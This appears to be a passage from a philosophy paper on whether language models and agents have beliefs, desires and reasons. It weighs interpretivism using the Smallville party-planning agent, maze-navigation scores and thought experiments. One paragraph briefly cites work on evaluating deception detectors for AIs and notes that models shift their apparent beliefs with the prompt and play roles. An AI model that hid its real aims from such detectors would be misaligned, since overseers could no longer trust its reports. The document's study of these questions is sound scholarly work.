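For an interpretivist, a language model has desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well, even if no special part of the model contains them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, require such an explanation to make accurate predictions, cover a wide range of circumstances, and be easy to use. We can easily say that an apple wants to fall, but this doesn't help us predict when it will want to. If we say that someone wants coffee, we can predict a good deal of what she will do in the next hour.

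By these conditions, they argue, interpretivists have a case for attributing beliefs to language models. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will say that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. In principle, we could predict these answers from the model's training and its billions of internal numbers, but nobody could do so in practice. We can easily predict most of them by supposing that the model believes what we told it. This can work even when the model makes things up. If it says that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can expect it to say that Lu's office is in Cambridge. But if it kept contradicting itself about Lu, the supposition would become useless, and if it did this on every subject, an interpretivist would deny that it had any beliefs.

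Desires are easier to attribute when the system does more than answer questions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss language agents, in which a program gives a language model a memory and prompts it to make plans. One of these agents, in a simulated town called Smallville, had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party written into its description. It invited all the residents, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their answers in its plans. Without the goal, there is little to connect these conversations. The goal is also more stable than anything in an ordinary chat, because the agent's program keeps it in a text file and uses it when making plans.

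A critic may object that this attributes desires too easily, since a thermometer is interpretable too. Interpretivists can answer by requiring that beliefs and desires explain a system *better* than a mechanical description does. Orseau and colleagues make this comparison. Smallville's party planner would probably meet the requirement, while a thermometer wouldn't.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, accept the intentional stance but find it hard to apply to language models. We can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. We can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and infer its beliefs from what it does, but we don't know what a language model wants, or whether it wants anything. Its apparent beliefs also depend heavily on the prompt, and it readily responds to a description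 of a situation by playing a role in it. If Mara says that she wants to be at work but stays on the sofa, we can compare her words with her conduct. When a model only produces text, we have nothing else to compare its words with. Smith and colleagues suggest that systems which act, such as those that write and run code, may be easier to interpret.

Other philosophers disagree about language models for reasons that don't depend on prediction. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that these models can't plausibly have the kinds of intentions their words would need to mean anything. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue from the models' internals that the models satisfy key conditions of several leading theories of mental representation. Interpretivists can welcome that conclusion, but their view doesn't depend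 on it.

The interpretivist case seems fairly good for an agent like the party planner, which has a lasting goal and ways to act on it. It is much weaker for the underlying language model, which would have planned a funeral just as readily if the file had contained that instruction. It may be better to attribute the desire for a party to the whole agent, including the file, and to leave open what desires, if any, the model itself has.

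### Predicting means and having reasons

If "reach the goal square" predicts what a system does in many different mazes, we can expect it to take the means to that goal in a new one. We could have predicted from GPT-OSS-20B's behavior in the mazes without keys that it would fetch a key when it needed one. This prediction assumes that the system can work out what the key is for and that its goal stays the same. A high score in earlier tests is some evidence for both, but such a score can't guarantee that the goal will last, whether or not the timing argument succeeds.

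A score is less useful for finding broken rules. Suppose that one mouse always wants cheese and slips one time in five. Another wants cheese only 60 per cent of the time, always gets it then, and otherwise goes left or right at random. The second mouse reaches the cheese with probability

$$0.6\times 1+0.4\times\tfrac{1}{2}=0.8,$$

so both mice score 0.28 bits. But the first mouse has lapses and the second has none. To tell them apart we would need other evidence, such as how long each one hesitates, or what a probe could find inside it.

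A perfect score shows that a system has *reasons* to take the means to its goal only if we also accept the derivation's first premise, which identifies reasons with whatever makes conduct interpretable. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly say that, under the intentional stance, a reason is the best explanation someone could give for an action. On this view, GPT-OSS-20B had a reason to fetch the key, because the best explanation of its detour is that the key opens the door. If so, it had this reason in the same sense that Mara has a reason to catch the 7:10.

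Someone who rejects the premise for people has no reason to accept it for machines. A robot that behaved like Quinn's man with the radios would score close to the maximum for the goal of having every radio playing. Quinn could still deny that it had any reason to turn one on, while Beesley's account implies that it did. Both would predict the same behaviour and calculate the same score, so no test of this kind could settle which of them is right.
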